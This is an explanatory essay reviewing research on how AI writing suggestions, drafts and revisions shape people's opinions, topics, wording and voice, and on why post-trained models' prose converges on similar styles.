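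The exact wording of a hedge strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of how language models express uncertainty, people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

### Confidence, at work and in newer models

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. According to Akgun and Toker's *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), participants who were more confident in the AI's ability reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability, or in their ability to judge the AI's output, reported more. General trust in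 AI made no significant difference. Welzel and Vincent add that some participants described their role as having changed from "doing" the work to "overseeing" it.

These answers are self-reported, and people who think of themselves as capable may also like to think of themselves as critical thinkers. The survey also can't show whether confidence in the AI makes people check its output less, or whether people stay confident because they rarely check.

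The experiments are also a few years old. They used simulated systems or text from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers set the advice to be wrong between 20% and 50% of the time. There seems to be no direct replication with a 2026 model yet. Because the error rates were fixed, better models don't invalidate what the experiments found about people. But a current model would get most of these questions right, so someone who checked every answer would do a lot of work for each mistake found.

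If the cost-benefit account is correct, people should check less as models become more accurate, and the overreliance rate could rise while the total harm falls. Suppose an older model gets 100 of 500 answers wrong and its users accept half of those, leaving them with 50 mistakes. A newer model gets 10 wrong, and its users, who check less, accept 9 of them. The overreliance rate rises from 50% to 90%, but users end up with 9 mistakes instead of 50.

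### What carries over to writing

Some writing suggestions can be plainly wrong. If an assistant changes "since Sunday" to "since Monday" in Rosa's letter about the heating, she can check the change against what happened. The student whose doubts about self-driving cars became a plan for introducing them could check the revised sentence against her own opinion. The findings about decisions, including that people miss mistakes in front of them, should apply fairly well to such cases. People probably miss more mistakes in longer texts. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes research in which people settled for answers they were less sure of when a problem took longer to solve. Someone looking for one altered claim in a three-page rewrite may also settle for being less sure.

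Most suggestions, however, contain no mistake of this kind. "We would appreciate a prompt repair" is grammatical, polite and true. If Rosa accepts ten such sentences, her letter may no longer sound like her, but she has accepted no wrong advice. Her overreliance rate, the share of wrong suggestions she accepts, is undefined because none were wrong. The 64% and 48% from the meal experiment therefore don't measure the effect on a writer's voice. Kim and colleagues chose medical searches for their study of hedging because correctness is fundamental there, unlike in creative writing. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know how far their results apply to open-ended tasks without a correct answer.

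Guo and colleagues' measure requires a right answer and the person's own answer from before the advice, but not a count of wrong advice. Nadia had written down her own answer first. Rosa may see a suggestion halfway through a sentence and never find out how she would have finished it. She can ask whether the result sounds like her, but there is no right answer to check against, and she has just read a good alternative. Researchers could make writers finish each sentence before they see a suggestion. That would record the writers' own versions, but it would also change the behaviour under study, since many people use inline suggestions to avoid finishing the sentence themselves.

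Writing has no answer key, so a writer may judge a text by an AI's score instead, as some did with the completeness score in the user-scenario study. The maze experiments rewarded correct answers. A writer trying to raise an AI's score may be as motivated as the participants in those experiments and still make the text worse.

The benefits and drawbacks are also spread differently in writing. Rosa saves effort the moment she presses the key, but any drawback comes later, perhaps when the landlord's office skims her letter because it looks like all the others. A student who borrows an argument may not notice the lack of practice until the exam. Other drawbacks fall mostly on other people. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of a research workshop, reports that AI use can lead groups of workers to produce a smaller and less varied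 set of ideas. No single worker has much reason to prevent that, because each gets the full benefit of a quick draft and bears only a small part of the loss.

The cost-benefit account predicts that people will accept harmful suggestions more readily when writing than when solving a maze for a cash prize, though none of these experiments tested this prediction. The same account also explains why writers might resist suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people rarely choose an automatic reply for an important email to their boss, because they care about the result. For people who enjoy writing, doing it themselves is a benefit. And writing a short, familiar sentence, like solving a small maze, takes hardly more effort than checking a suggestion.

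If this view is right, people will rely on suggestions most when writing is hard for them, for example in an unfamiliar kind of text or a second language. The scenario writers fit that description, since many had never written such a text before. People with little confidence in their writing may also be the least likely to question what the AI offers. But suggestions often help these people most. A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether someone has given up on their own wording or has sensibly taken better wording than they could have produced.

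## How a suggestion on the screen changes the next sentence

An acceptance rate also misses the influence of suggestions that writers reject. In one study, a participant was reviewing a film when the editor suggested the words "but the writing is also pretty good". The participant disagreed, rejected it, and then wrote "the writing of the film was weird". They later explained that seeing the word "writing" had given them the topic.

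### Ideas, wording and typing

In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) asked 14 students and recent graduates in India to think aloud while they wrote two film reviews, the first unaided and the second with inline suggestions. The participants, none of them native English speakers, then watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. The suggestions came from versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that the researchers had trained further on either enthusiastic or hostile reviews, so some participants kept getting suggestions that expressed opinions they didn't share.

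The study uses an influential psychological model to interpret these sessions. In this model, a writer does four jobs, in no fixed order: coming up with an idea, putting it into words, typing the words, and judging the result. A suggestion can help with any of the first three. The reviewer of the "weird" writing took only an idea. Another participant was about to call a film "warm and funny", noticed "heartwarming" in a suggestion, and wrote "funny and heartwarming" instead. A third accepted "trying to figure out" because they had been about to type those words. The same person also borrowed a sentence pattern, writing "great acting, effective cinematography, beautiful music" after seeing "great acting, good storyline and a great cast".

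Suggestions add to the work of judging text, because writers have to evaluate each one. Bhat and colleagues suspect that this extra work tires writers, who may then judge less critically.

The effect of a suggestion depended largely on what the writer already had in mind. When writers had an idea ready, the researchers never saw them drop it for a suggested one, though the writers often gave up their own wording. Writers who were stuck were much more open to suggestions, and one took a suggestion because "I didn't have anything else in mind". Writers who read a suggestion while forming a sentence could lose the sentence, and one participant began to hurry from point to point to avoid this.

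Writers who loved a film dismissed suggestions that it was terrible. Suggestions seem to have been more persuasive when they were closer to the writer's own opinion. One participant, who had rated a film 5 out of 10, kept getting negative suggestions and wrote a harsher review than planned, partly because they believed the suggestions reflected what people on the internet thought of the film. GPT-2 was actually continuing the review in the hostile style the researchers had trained it to use, without searching the internet.

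Fourteen people are enough to show that these effects happen, but not how often. Everyone also wrote the unaided review first, and about a different film, so differences between the two reviews may have causes other than the suggestions. One participant praised the acting in the first film over several sentences and then, with suggestions, wrote "The acting was flat and the writing was terrible." The suggestions included many sentences like that, but this participant had also liked the second film much less.

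### Reading instead of thinking

A fast assistant often shows a suggestion before the writer has an idea ready. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a later study also led by Bhat, reports interviews with 19 people in the US and the UK who had just written a short opinion on social media's effect on society. As they wrote, inline suggestions appeared whenever they paused for a second or two, and the researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. During the interview, each person watched a replay of their writing session and described what they had been thinking.

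Writers pause to think, and a suggestion that appears during the pause gives them something to read. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

Next, people asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion. This took less effort than working out what they thought, and most accepted a suggestion if it broadly matched their view or at least didn't contradict it. Someone who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Polished prose also made people more likely to accept suggestions, and two participants eventually did so without reading to the end. Others rejected suggestions that didn't sound like their own writing or that described something they had never experienced.

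Finally, people adapted the suggestions they accepted. They shortened them, changed "however" to "but", or added examples from their own lives, though they usually kept the main point. People who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes argued against it, so they still wrote about its topic.

Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. Rosa, for example, might type "The heating has been off since Sunday and" and pause, about to think of her daughter's coat. The assistant then suggests "we would appreciate a prompt repair". She does want that, so she accepts the suggestion and adds "because the bedroom is getting damp". The damp is real and she wrote those last words herself, but they give a reason for a request that the assistant phrased. She leaves out the coat without deciding to, because the suggestion appeared before she thought of it.

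The people interviewed felt in control because they could reject or edit anything the assistant suggested, but they could not choose which ideas it offered.

The participant who gave up on writing about the benefits of social media seems to contradict the film reviews, where nobody abandoned an idea they already had. But writers may protect a half-formed sentence better than a general plan. One film reviewer, for example, believed that a review shouldn't open with an opinion, but opened with one in response to a suggestion.

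### Topics and opinions

Interviews depend on what people remember and can explain. For a larger test, *Reactive Writers* also analyses the logs of an earlier experiment. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest got inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

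The suggestions shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Because participants were assigned an assistant at random, this is good evidence that suggestions can change what people say they think, at least for a few minutes. Bhat and colleagues cite later work that found such shifts on a range of social issues. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant very one-sided to see what was possible, so an ordinary assistant would probably have a weaker effect.

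The reanalysis covers 1,291 of the sessions and sorts both the suggestions and the posts into 20 topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about harms such as addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about staying in touch with friends and the wider world. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text people wrote with it.

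Some of the suggestions' influence is accepted text, since about 31% of the average assisted post came from the assistant. But the suggested topics also appeared in what people typed themselves. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times when only their own words counted. If 20% of people would have mentioned loneliness without a suggestion, those ratios correspond to about 50% and 29% mentioning it after seeing one.

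The odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continues whatever the writer has begun. Somebody who starts writing about loneliness gets suggestions about loneliness. Comparing people who had the positive assistant, the critical one or none avoids this problem.

The logs also fit the idea that suggestions take up attention. Although the assistant supplied almost a third of the text, people who had it finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. (The published test of this difference implies about 1,515 sessions, more than the 1,291 in the analysis.) Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds per post. If people without the assistant had been shown suggestions under the same rules, the suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds, based on how long those people paused. People with the assistant probably spent most of the extra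 time reading and judging the suggestions.

### Fewer unexpected words

Suggestions affected wording even when they were only one word long. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write "specific and accurate" captions for 12 photos on a touchscreen keyboard. For four photos the keyboard always showed three likely next words, for four it showed them only when its language model was fairly confident, and for four it showed none. The researchers counted a word as predictable if it was among the model's top three predictions before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard had shown those predictions.

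Captions written with constant suggestions contained about 5.6 unpredictable words, compared with about 6.7 without suggestions. They were also slightly shorter, at 13.9 words instead of 14.6. The number of predictable words hardly changed, so people mainly left out unpredictable words.

Arnold and colleagues propose two ways a suggestion may change what someone writes. Someone about to type "on a green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested after "on a", accept it, and never type "green". Or they may see "man" and use it instead of "hitter". Of the 436 captions that people wrote without suggestions, 299 had at least one place where a suggestion could have led the writer to skip a word. Captions written with constant suggestions seemed to contain fewer adjectives, especially colours, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data.

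People still had good reasons to like the suggestions. Most typed faster with them, especially slow typists, and they found the task less demanding. People wrote a third of the captions without suggestions, but those included 73 of the 124 captions with typos.

In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable than single-word suggestions did. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, varied how many phrases people could choose from. Their 156 participants each wrote four short emails with up to six suggestions at a time, each at most four words long, from a GPT-2 model trained further on business email.

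| Suggestions in the list | Time per email | Words per email | Words from suggestions | Lists from which people took a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 seconds | 44.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 188 seconds | 44.6 | 14.7 | 10% |
| 3 | 209 seconds | 48.0 | 21.5 | 15% |
| 6 | 247 seconds | 47.2 | 19.7 | 19% |

People took clearly longer to write emails with six suggestions than with one or none. The differences in email length could be due to chance. A longer list apparently helped people find a phrase that suited them, since they changed 18% of the phrases they accepted from lists of six, compared with 26% when they saw only one suggestion. Non-native speakers accepted suggestions more often than native speakers.

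Lehmann and colleagues cite a study by Buschek and colleagues for the rise in standard phrases. In a birthday email to a manager, phrases with "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. Parts of "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common when people wrote with them. Buschek and colleagues picked out the phrases that differed most, so these figures don't measure the average effect. Native speakers typically disagreed that the suggestions had made them use phrases they wouldn't have used on their own, while non-native speakers were typically neutral.

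The same person could also use suggestions very differently from one moment to the next. In the logs, people sometimes typed in bursts and ignored the list, and sometimes accepted several phrases in a row, so calling someone a heavy or light user of suggestions hides this variation.

Suggestions can also make texts longer, as Lehmann and colleagues found in a study of 18 people writing on phones with help from GPT-2. The system offered phrases of eight to twelve words, or kept adding text until the writer stopped it. The length of the suggestions may explain why some shorten texts and others lengthen them, since tapping a single word can let a writer skip an adjective, while tapping a twelve-word phrase adds a clause.

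### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

A stronger model predicts text more accurately, but its first suggestions are still based on little information about the writer. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, with 60 people in India and 58 in the US. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking for two weeks' leave. The study randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive inline suggestions of up to ten words.

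The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food text and Christmas for the festival text. The model could suggest Indian things, but only after the writer had provided some Indian context.

| | India | US | Effect size (Cliff's delta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% | 0.27 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% | 0.29 |
| Average time per text, without and with suggestions | 278 and 180 seconds | 232 and 161 seconds | 0.50 in India, 0.33 in the US |

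Cliff's delta is the chance that a random value from one group is higher than a random value from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. A delta of 0.27 means that a random Indian text would contain a larger share of AI text than a random American text about 64% of the time. The first two differences are therefore small. They are also less certain than the published p-values indicate, because the tests treat four texts by one person as if four people had written them.

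With the AI, Indians saved 35% of their writing time and Americans 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures don't support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that Americans gained more. The researchers based it on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted, and anyone who accepts many suggestions will tend to score low on that measure, however useful each one was.

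Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of texts and Americans in 59.4%, a difference the paper also reports as a large effect (Cohen's d of 0.91). That effect size comes from comparing 100 random resamplings of each group's texts. Averages of resampled texts vary far less than individual texts, so a small gap looks large. This gap of about four percentage points could also be due to chance.

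The central finding is that, with suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans, both in the foods and festivals they chose and in describing their own from a Western point of view. Reactive writing would help explain this. Someone who types "My favorite food is" and sees "pizza" may accept it because they like pizza, even if it isn't their favorite.

A stronger model still influenced what people wrote. It saved them much more time than GPT-3 had in the social media experiment, though the tasks and the length of the suggestions also differed. None of these results come from a current assistant, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and even the interviews in *Reactive Writers* used a model based on GPT-3.

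### Traces of a suggestion that nobody copied

People can also read a suggestion and then write everything themselves. Welzel and Vincent looked for the traces this leaves in their experiment with the O. Henry story, in which Bob comes back after twenty years to meet Jimmy, the policeman. Each of the 47 participants did two tasks:

- In the analytical task, they judged whether Bob's decision to wait for Jimmy was wise, using two details from the story. The AI suggestion was a direct answer, a finished paragraph that called Bob's wait "a tragic misjudgment".
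- In the creative task, they retold the final scene from Jimmy's point of view. The suggestion was the five-stage scaffold.

The researchers varied which task came first and which one came with a suggestion. They had excluded seven other people for using outside tools.

The simplest of their four measures is word overlap, or Jaccard similarity. For two texts with the sets of distinct words $A$ and $B$, it is

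$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a suggestion reads "Jimmy chooses duty over friendship" and a participant writes "Jimmy put his duty before his friend". The suggestion has five distinct words and the participant's sentence has six, counting "his" once. They share two of their nine distinct words, "Jimmy" and "duty", so the overlap is 2/9, or about 0.22. That is low for two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. "Friendship chooses duty over Jimmy" would score 1, the maximum, because word order doesn't count.

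Two of the other measures turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the numbers in both lists are in the same proportions, and 0 when the lists have nothing in common.

- **Structure:** A program reduces every word to its dictionary form and adds its word class, such as "choose, verb". The numbers reflect how often each of these terms occurs and how distinctive it is. Despite the name, this measure also ignores word order, so it is closer to a second measure of vocabulary.
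- **Meaning:** The list of numbers is an embedding, which a language model calculates to represent what a text means. The two sentences about Jimmy should score high.
- **Sentiment:** A program labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and the score reflects how well the labels in the two texts match.

The table gives the average similarity to the suggestion, first for people who hadn't seen it and then for people who had.

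| Measure | Both tasks | Analytical task, direct answer | Creative task, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093, 0.108 (p = 0.050) | 0.104, 0.128 (p = 0.003) | 0.082, 0.087 (p = 0.582) |
| Structure | 0.025, 0.042 (p = 0.029) | 0.035, 0.061 (p = 0.022) | 0.015, 0.021 (p = 0.393) |
| Meaning | 0.642, 0.676 (p = 0.086) | 0.670, 0.707 (p = 0.257) | 0.615, 0.643 (p = 0.129) |
| Sentiment | 0.040, 0.092 (p = 0.004) | 0.070, 0.147 (p = 0.002) | 0.011, 0.036 (p = 0.021) |

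All twelve averages rose slightly. If the direct answer and a participant's text each had 100 distinct words, an increase in overlap from 0.104 to 0.128 would mean about 23 shared words instead of 19. Making twelve comparisons also raises the odds of getting a low p-value by chance. Of the eight comparisons for the separate tasks, only word overlap and sentiment with the direct answer would pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

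People who had a suggestion took about three minutes longer on the analytical task and nearly five minutes longer on the creative task, though both differences could be due to chance. When asked, 28 of the 47 said they would have done the task differently without the suggestion. Fifteen mentioned different ideas or content, and eleven mentioned different wording or grammar.

The experiment can't show whether scaffolds preserve more of people's own writing than direct answers do because, as Welzel and Vincent acknowledge, direct answers appeared only in the analytical task and scaffolds only in the creative one. Retelling a scene calls for action and dialogue, so people might have borrowed few words from a direct answer there as well.

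Word overlap also makes the scaffold look less influential than it may have been. The scaffold had fewer than 50 distinct words, so a story with 200 distinct words could use all of them and still score only about 0.2. The direct answer had more than 100, which would allow a score above 0.5. More people said they had used the scaffold (22) than the direct answer (15), although the two groups were about the same size. To find out which form of help influences writers less, researchers would have to offer both forms for both tasks and compare ideas as well as words.

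## What a model does to style and meaning when it drafts or revises

People who accept a few suggested words at a time write most of their text themselves. Someone who asks for a rewrite or a full draft can get the model's wording in every sentence, so its typical style matters much more.

### Why model prose tends to sound alike

Models tend to suggest common phrases because those are the most likely continuations, but this only partly explains why their writing is so similar. A base model, which has only learned to predict the next word, still writes in many different ways. Much of that variety disappears during post-training, the later training that turns it into a helpful assistant.

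Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of fairly small models whose developers release a copy from every stage of training. They had each copy answer the same requests 16 times and used embeddings to calculate how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 sets of tasks.

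| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers | Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | −4% | −23% |
| Practising tasks that a program can score | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Think was trained on example answers from only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues believe this is why Think lost so much variety so early. That is plausible, but the two versions also differ in other ways. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that places the loss in the second stage, so the stage at which variety is lost probably depends on the model.

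The base model's 16 attempts at a story were about as varied as seven completely different stories, while the finished models' attempts were about as varied as two or three. Think's vocabulary had become more varied, so it was telling similar stories in different words. However, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Human taste may be part of the cause. In the second stage, the better and worse answers often come from people who compare two answers and pick one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these raters favour familiar-sounding text and that training exaggerates their preference. When several answers are equally good, their formula predicts

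$$p_{\text{after}}(y)\propto p_{\text{before}}(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good ways to end a letter, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\gamma$ is 3, the probabilities after training are 78%, 17% and 5%. Most users now get the first ending, though the raters may have preferred it only slightly.

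Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. This fits the theory, but the more typical answer may also have been better in other ways, such as being clearer.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before post-training and one after, and had both continue the text. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained version's. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9.

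Juzek and Ward then asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with many of the words that become more common after post-training and one with few. People chose the abstract with more of them 52.4% of the time, which Juzek and Ward call a systematic preference. But in the analysis that accounts for the same people rating many pairs, they tested whether 52.4% differs from zero, when they should have tested whether it differs from 50%. The published figures give a plausible range of about 49% to 56%, so the preference could be chance. People chose abstracts containing "nuanced" slightly less than half the time, at 46.6%. The evidence that these words become more common after post-training is therefore much stronger than the evidence that raters' preferences explain the increase.

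Training can also add preferences that raters never had. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use its scores to train the assistant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as flattery, wordiness and vagueness had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. An assistant trained on such scores could learn a style that people slightly dislike.

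Models may lose some variety even when they aren't trained on ratings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial language whose true probabilities were known. With very little training data the models were too varied, but most ended up less varied than the language itself.

Models from different companies also give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports. In its best-known example, the models' metaphors about time fall into just two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found many more than two groups, but 80.5% of the 750 answers still compared time to a river. Time was also one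 of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study collected metaphors from people, many of whom might also choose a river.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that answers to the same request will always look somewhat alike. Of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% were still similar enough to count as convergence by the standard used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Pairs in that study met the standard two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't seem to explain all of the similarity.

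Post-training doesn't remove variety completely. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix the loss of variety just by changing how people use a finished model, but the only change they tested was switching off its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing by asking a model for several answers and the probability of each. An ordinary request for a story about a bear kept producing an old bear ambling through a forest, while the new request produced, among others, Bernard, a bear who works as a tax accountant in Seattle.

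### The recurring features

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) made an early catalogue of the flaws in AI-written prose. They took about 1,000 published paragraphs, mostly fiction from *The New Yorker*, and turned each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote paragraphs for a third of the instructions. Eighteen people trained in creative writing then made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories, the four largest of which accounted for 83% of the edits.

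| Problem | Share of edits | Model's words | Editor's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | 28% | "seemed to hover between dawn and dusk" | "hovered between dawn and dusk" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "His words started to slur, blurring one into the next." |
| Unnecessary explanation | 18% | "cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | "cast a long shadow" |
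| Cliché | 17% | "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back." |

The other categories were overwrought prose, lack of detail and inconsistent tense. Editors mostly replaced text (74% of edits) or deleted it (18%), but sometimes they had to supply a fact where the model's text was vague. One model-written paragraph contained the phrase "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them", which could describe almost any awkward silence. The editor changed this to "time to think of what to say" and added what the character had left unsaid: "She hadn't told them her boyfriend was black".

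The models repeated certain words and phrases, even though their instructions told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language. "Unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their paragraphs, and "sense of", "weight of" and "mix of" were common in them but rare or absent in the published ones. Editors changed phrases built like "a mix of pride and" 54% of the time. All three models had similar flaws in similar proportions, which surprised Chakrabarty and colleagues. They suggest that the companies may use overlapping training data, or train models on text from one another's models.

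The catalogue is a good guide to what trained writers dislike in model prose, but it doesn't show that ordinary people write better. Professionals wrote the human paragraphs, and nobody edited them for comparison. The editors also had different tastes. When three of them worked on the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked overlapped by only 57% on average.

People also associate AI with sentences like "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted this "not X, but Y" pattern and its variants in text by three Claude models. They occurred 33.5 times per 10,000 words in the models' speeches, compared with 14.9 in speeches by people. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less than people did (1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2), and the other five genres showed no clear difference. The human speeches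 were by figures such as Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. Still, the results suggest that a model can overuse a construction in one kind of text and underuse it in another.

### Essays with and without a model

Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment shows how people feel about model prose in their own essays. They randomly assigned native English speakers in the US to write about money and happiness, 55 with a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini and 45 without one. The 28 chatbot users who took less than 40% of their text from it counted as light users, and the other 27 as heavy users.

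Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a survey question. Heavy users also felt less creative, by about half a standard deviation. But they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group, and reported struggling about as much to write them.

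An AI judge classified each essay's position. The proportion of neutral essays, which didn't argue for or against the idea that money leads to happiness, was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase. If 20% of the control group's essays had been neutral (an invented figure), about 34% of the heavy users' would have been.

Abdulhai and colleagues take this to mean that the essays failed to convey what their writers thought. That may be true, but people chose how heavily to use the chatbot. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more likely to ask for a complete essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who didn't would have avoided this problem, but the published comparisons separate heavy users from light ones. Self-selection is a less likely explanation for the loss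 of voice, since heavy users took at least 40% of their words from a model.

Light users, who mostly wanted information or advice from the chatbot, rated their essays much as the control group did. A map based on embeddings showed that their essays also covered a similar range of meanings, while the heavy users' essays formed a separate, tight cluster. The chatbot still influenced light users somewhat, since they cited expert opinions, which people without it rarely did. Like heavy users, they chose how much to use the chatbot, and they may have been more confident writers. The result shows that people can use a chatbot and keep their voice, but it doesn't establish that light use would preserve everyone's voice.

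Using a model may also change the substance of professional writing. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a large AI conference, each of which had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed entirely to a model. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. (The paper's summary gives the difference as a full point, which these figures don't support.) Human reviewers were 58% more likely to list unclear writing as a weakness, while reproducibility came up more than twice as often in the AI reviews. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews apparently let it make some of the judgments too.

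### What changes in a revision

Asking a model to revise a finished draft seems safer, because the writer has already decided what to say. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021. The students had revised their essays without AI after receiving feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own.

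One of their measures is Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the shares of word $w$ in each text, and $M(w)$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\frac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

Suppose Rosa writes "My heating is off" and an assistant changes it to "The heating is off". Each word makes up a quarter of its sentence. "Heating", "is" and "off" have the same share in both sentences, so they add nothing to the score. "My" has a share of 1/4 in the first sentence and an average share of 1/8 across the two, so it adds ½ × ¼ × log₂ 2, or 1/8. "The" adds the same amount, for a total of 0.25. The score ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no words in common.

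In this example, one word in four changed and the score is exactly 0.25, but real texts repeat words, so the score doesn't match the share of changed words as exactly. Some programs also report the square root of the divergence. The scores below are therefore best used to compare models with people, and don't give the percentage of words replaced.

The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 0.476 when given a general instruction to revise the essay. GPT-5 mini made the largest changes, and many of its essays scored above 0.7.

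The models also made the essays less personal. In these general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. The models' versions also contained more emotional words, both positive and negative, and more analytical language.

One student wrote that the technology "may sound like some futuristic fabrication from Back to the Future", but that companies were testing it "even as this piece is being written". Gemini, told to expand the essay, wrote about "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible reality". This keeps the information but loses the film reference and the sense that someone was writing while the cars were being tested.

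All three models also tended to shift the essays' meaning in the same direction, while the students' revisions shifted it less and in many directions. None of these measures shows whether an essay improved. Students who revise for a study may change too little, and a teacher might well prefer some of the models' versions.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models make large changes even when asked for minimal edits. But their "minimal" instruction was to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so a model that replaced half the words was following it.

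The grammar instruction is a fairer test because it asked the model only to revise the essay for grammar. In the main comparison, however, the model also received the expert's feedback, which could include comments on claims, evidence and reasoning, so it was asked to improve the argument as well as fix the grammar.

Without the feedback, the grammar revisions changed the meaning very little. As measured by one type of embedding, the essays shifted by an average of 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. When asked to rewrite the essays at a similar length, also without feedback, the models shifted them by 0.347 and 0.240. This suggests that people can preserve most of their meaning by asking only for grammar corrections.

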